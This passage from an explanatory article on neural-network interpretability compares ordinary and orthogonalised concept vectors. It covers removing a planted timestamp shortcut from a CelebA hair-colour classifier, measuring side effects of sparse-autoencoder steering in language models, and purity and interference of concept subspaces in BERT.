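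Both the ordinary and the orthogonalised vector added a necktie. The ordinary vector also added a mustache and eyeglasses, while the orthogonalised one mostly did not. The evidence is again qualitative, consisting of a few faces, and it comes from an image generator rather than a classifier.

The examples also can't show every kind of side effect, because they use clean-shaven faces. An added mustache is visible on these faces, but if orthogonalisation had turned the necktie vector so far that it removed mustaches, the error wouldn't show. Adding neckties to men with mustaches would reveal it. Someone repeating the test could run separate classifiers for all 40 attributes on many generated faces and compare the two vectors at step sizes that add equally visible neckties. Otherwise the orthogonalised vector could appear more selective only because it changes the faces less.

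### Removing a timestamp

For their quantitative test, Erogullari and colleagues planted a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the CelebA photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, then trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair. They also added a white box of random size and position to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without one, so that the timestamp and box vectors would overlap.

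The team computed pattern-CAVs for the timestamp, the box and the 40 original attributes, and trained them for 500 epochs with the weighted orthogonality loss (α = 1, β = 100). They then removed the timestamp with P-ClArC, a method that sets every activation's component along a CAV to its average among images without the artefact. They tested the network on clean images, which had no timestamp or box, and on attacked images, all of which had a timestamp:

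| Network | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | high accuracy | much lower accuracy |
| Ordinary timestamp vector removed | significantly lower than without removal | slightly better than without removal |
| Orthogonalised timestamp vector removed | high accuracy | high accuracy |

The accuracies appear in a chart without exact figures. The orthogonalised vector also located the timestamp more precisely. A larger share of its heatmap's relevance fell on the timestamp, while the ordinary vector's heatmap also highlighted the box.

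Removing a random direction would hardly affect the network's performance on clean images, but it wouldn't help with attacked ones either. If the network does well on both test sets after a vector is removed, that vector must contain much of the timestamp signal and little that the network needs to recognise blond hair.

The damage to clean images probably has more to do with blond hair than with the box. About 15% of CelebA faces have blond hair, and at that rate the timestamp label would correlate at about 0.58 with blond hair but only 0.30 with the box. The ordinary timestamp vector would then contain a large blond-hair component, and removing the vector would erase part of what the network is supposed to detect. The orthogonality loss could separate the timestamp from blond hair, because "Blond Hair" is one of the 42 labelled concepts.

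A test with a single planted shortcut can therefore show that orthogonalisation can reduce collateral damage when the main correlated features have labels, but not how often it will do so with naturally occurring shortcuts. A timestamp is also an easy case because it is unrelated in meaning to hair colour.

Bareeva and colleagues limit collateral damage by correcting only some images, without changing any vectors. P-ClArC assumes that all other concepts are orthogonal to the artefact, but they found that this is rarely true. In their example, a network relies on hurdles to recognise horses in show-jumping photographs, and suppressing hurdles can also suppress stripes, which the network needs to recognise zebras. Their method makes the correction only when a condition holds, such as the network predicting "horse" or a detector finding a hurdle. They report that this does less harm than correcting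 every image. However, an image that triggers the correction still loses whatever overlaps with the artefact.

### Side effects between separate directions

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested side effects more systematically in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a longer list of features, most of them zero. Each feature has its own direction in the model's activations.

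Most features responded to only one concept, so by the usual measures they were well separated. The team then took the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as "positive sentiment", and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They measured the effects on all four concepts in the model's last layer, and defined selectivity as the size of the effect on the target concept divided by the sum of the effects on the others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the kind of autoencoder and the correlation in the training data.

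These figures are better than they look. If every concept value counts separately, the sum covers seven to nine side effects, so a feature that affected every concept value equally would have a selectivity of only 0.11 to 0.14. But the side effects were still substantial, and the features' separate responses did not reveal them.

Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² (the share of variance that the sum predicts) of 0.98 or more. They conclude that the features operate in separate spaces and don't interact, although one feature alone can change several concepts. Additive effects show only that the features don't interact, not that they operate in separate spaces, because even two identical directions would have additive effects in a purely linear model.

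Steering along one of two orthogonal directions can still change the other concept's score. Suppose that d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1) are the steering vectors for beards and neckties, and that the later layers calculate a beard score with the weights (1, 0.5) and a necktie score with (0.5, 1). Adding d₁ raises the beard score by 1 and the necktie score by 0.5. Adding d₂ raises the beard score by 0.5 and the necktie score by 1. Adding both raises each score by 1.5, the sum of the separate effects. The cosine between d₁ and d₂ is 0, but it only compares the steering vectors with each other. The side effects depend on the angle between each steering vector and the weights that the later layers use for the other concept.

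Mueller and colleagues suggest that methods that optimise for orthogonality may fail to find concepts that can be controlled independently. Their experiment doesn't test CAVs in convolutional networks, and it uses sentences simpler than natural text. The features that best detect a concept in the input may also differ from those that best control it in the output, which could explain some of the poor selectivity. The same distinction exists for CAVs, between filters and patterns.

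### Side effects in one direction

Side effects between concepts need not be mutual. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) studies a text model, BERT, and a speech model, HuBERT. It represents a concept as a subspace, which can have several dimensions. Purity measures how poorly a classifier predicts a second concept from the subspace alone, and interference measures how poorly a classifier predicts that second concept after the subspace is removed. Good separation means high purity and low interference.

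In one experiment, they used BERT's representations of short biographies with labels for two genders and 28 professions. These are the error rates for subspaces found with LEACE, a method designed to erase a concept:

| Subspace | Concept to predict | Error with everything | Error after removing the subspace | Error with the subspace alone | Error when always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
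| Gender | profession | 25.3% | 26.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Profession | gender | 0.9% | 15.1% | 26.6% | 46.5% |

Removing gender barely affects the prediction of professions, but removing profession makes gender much harder to predict. Naowarat and colleagues attribute this largely to the number of dimensions each concept takes up. Gender has only one, which is unlikely to contain much information about 28 professions, whereas the profession subspace has many and can easily include some gender information.

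Each CAV spans only one dimension, so this explanation doesn't carry over directly. Two CAVs can still affect each other's scores unequally if one concept changes the activations more than the other. Suppose a beard changes the activations by (3, 0) and a necktie changes them by (0.6, 0.8). The cosine is 0.6 in either order. With vectors of length 1 in these directions, a necktie raises the beard score by 0.6, a fifth of the 3 that a beard adds, so the beard vector is still usable as a detector. But a beard raises the necktie score by 1.8, while a necktie raises it by only 1, so the necktie vector mostly detects beards.

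The framework also checks whether removing a subspace also removes the concept. With logistic regression instead of LEACE, the gender subspace predicted gender with 99.3% accuracy, but a new classifier was still 98.7% accurate after that subspace was removed. LEACE's subspace predicted gender just as well, and removing it reduced the accuracy to 58.6%, close to the 53.5% from guessing. BERT evidently stores gender information in more than one place. A CAV can therefore detect a concept almost perfectly and be orthogonal to every other CAV, yet removing it may leave the concept nearly intact. Training a new classifier on the edited activations is a simple test for this.

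For 40 concepts, a symmetric measure such as cosine similarity gives 780 values, one for each pair. Measuring how steering with each vector affects every concept gives 1,600 values, of which 40 are effects on the intended concepts and 1,560 are effects on other concepts, two for each pair.
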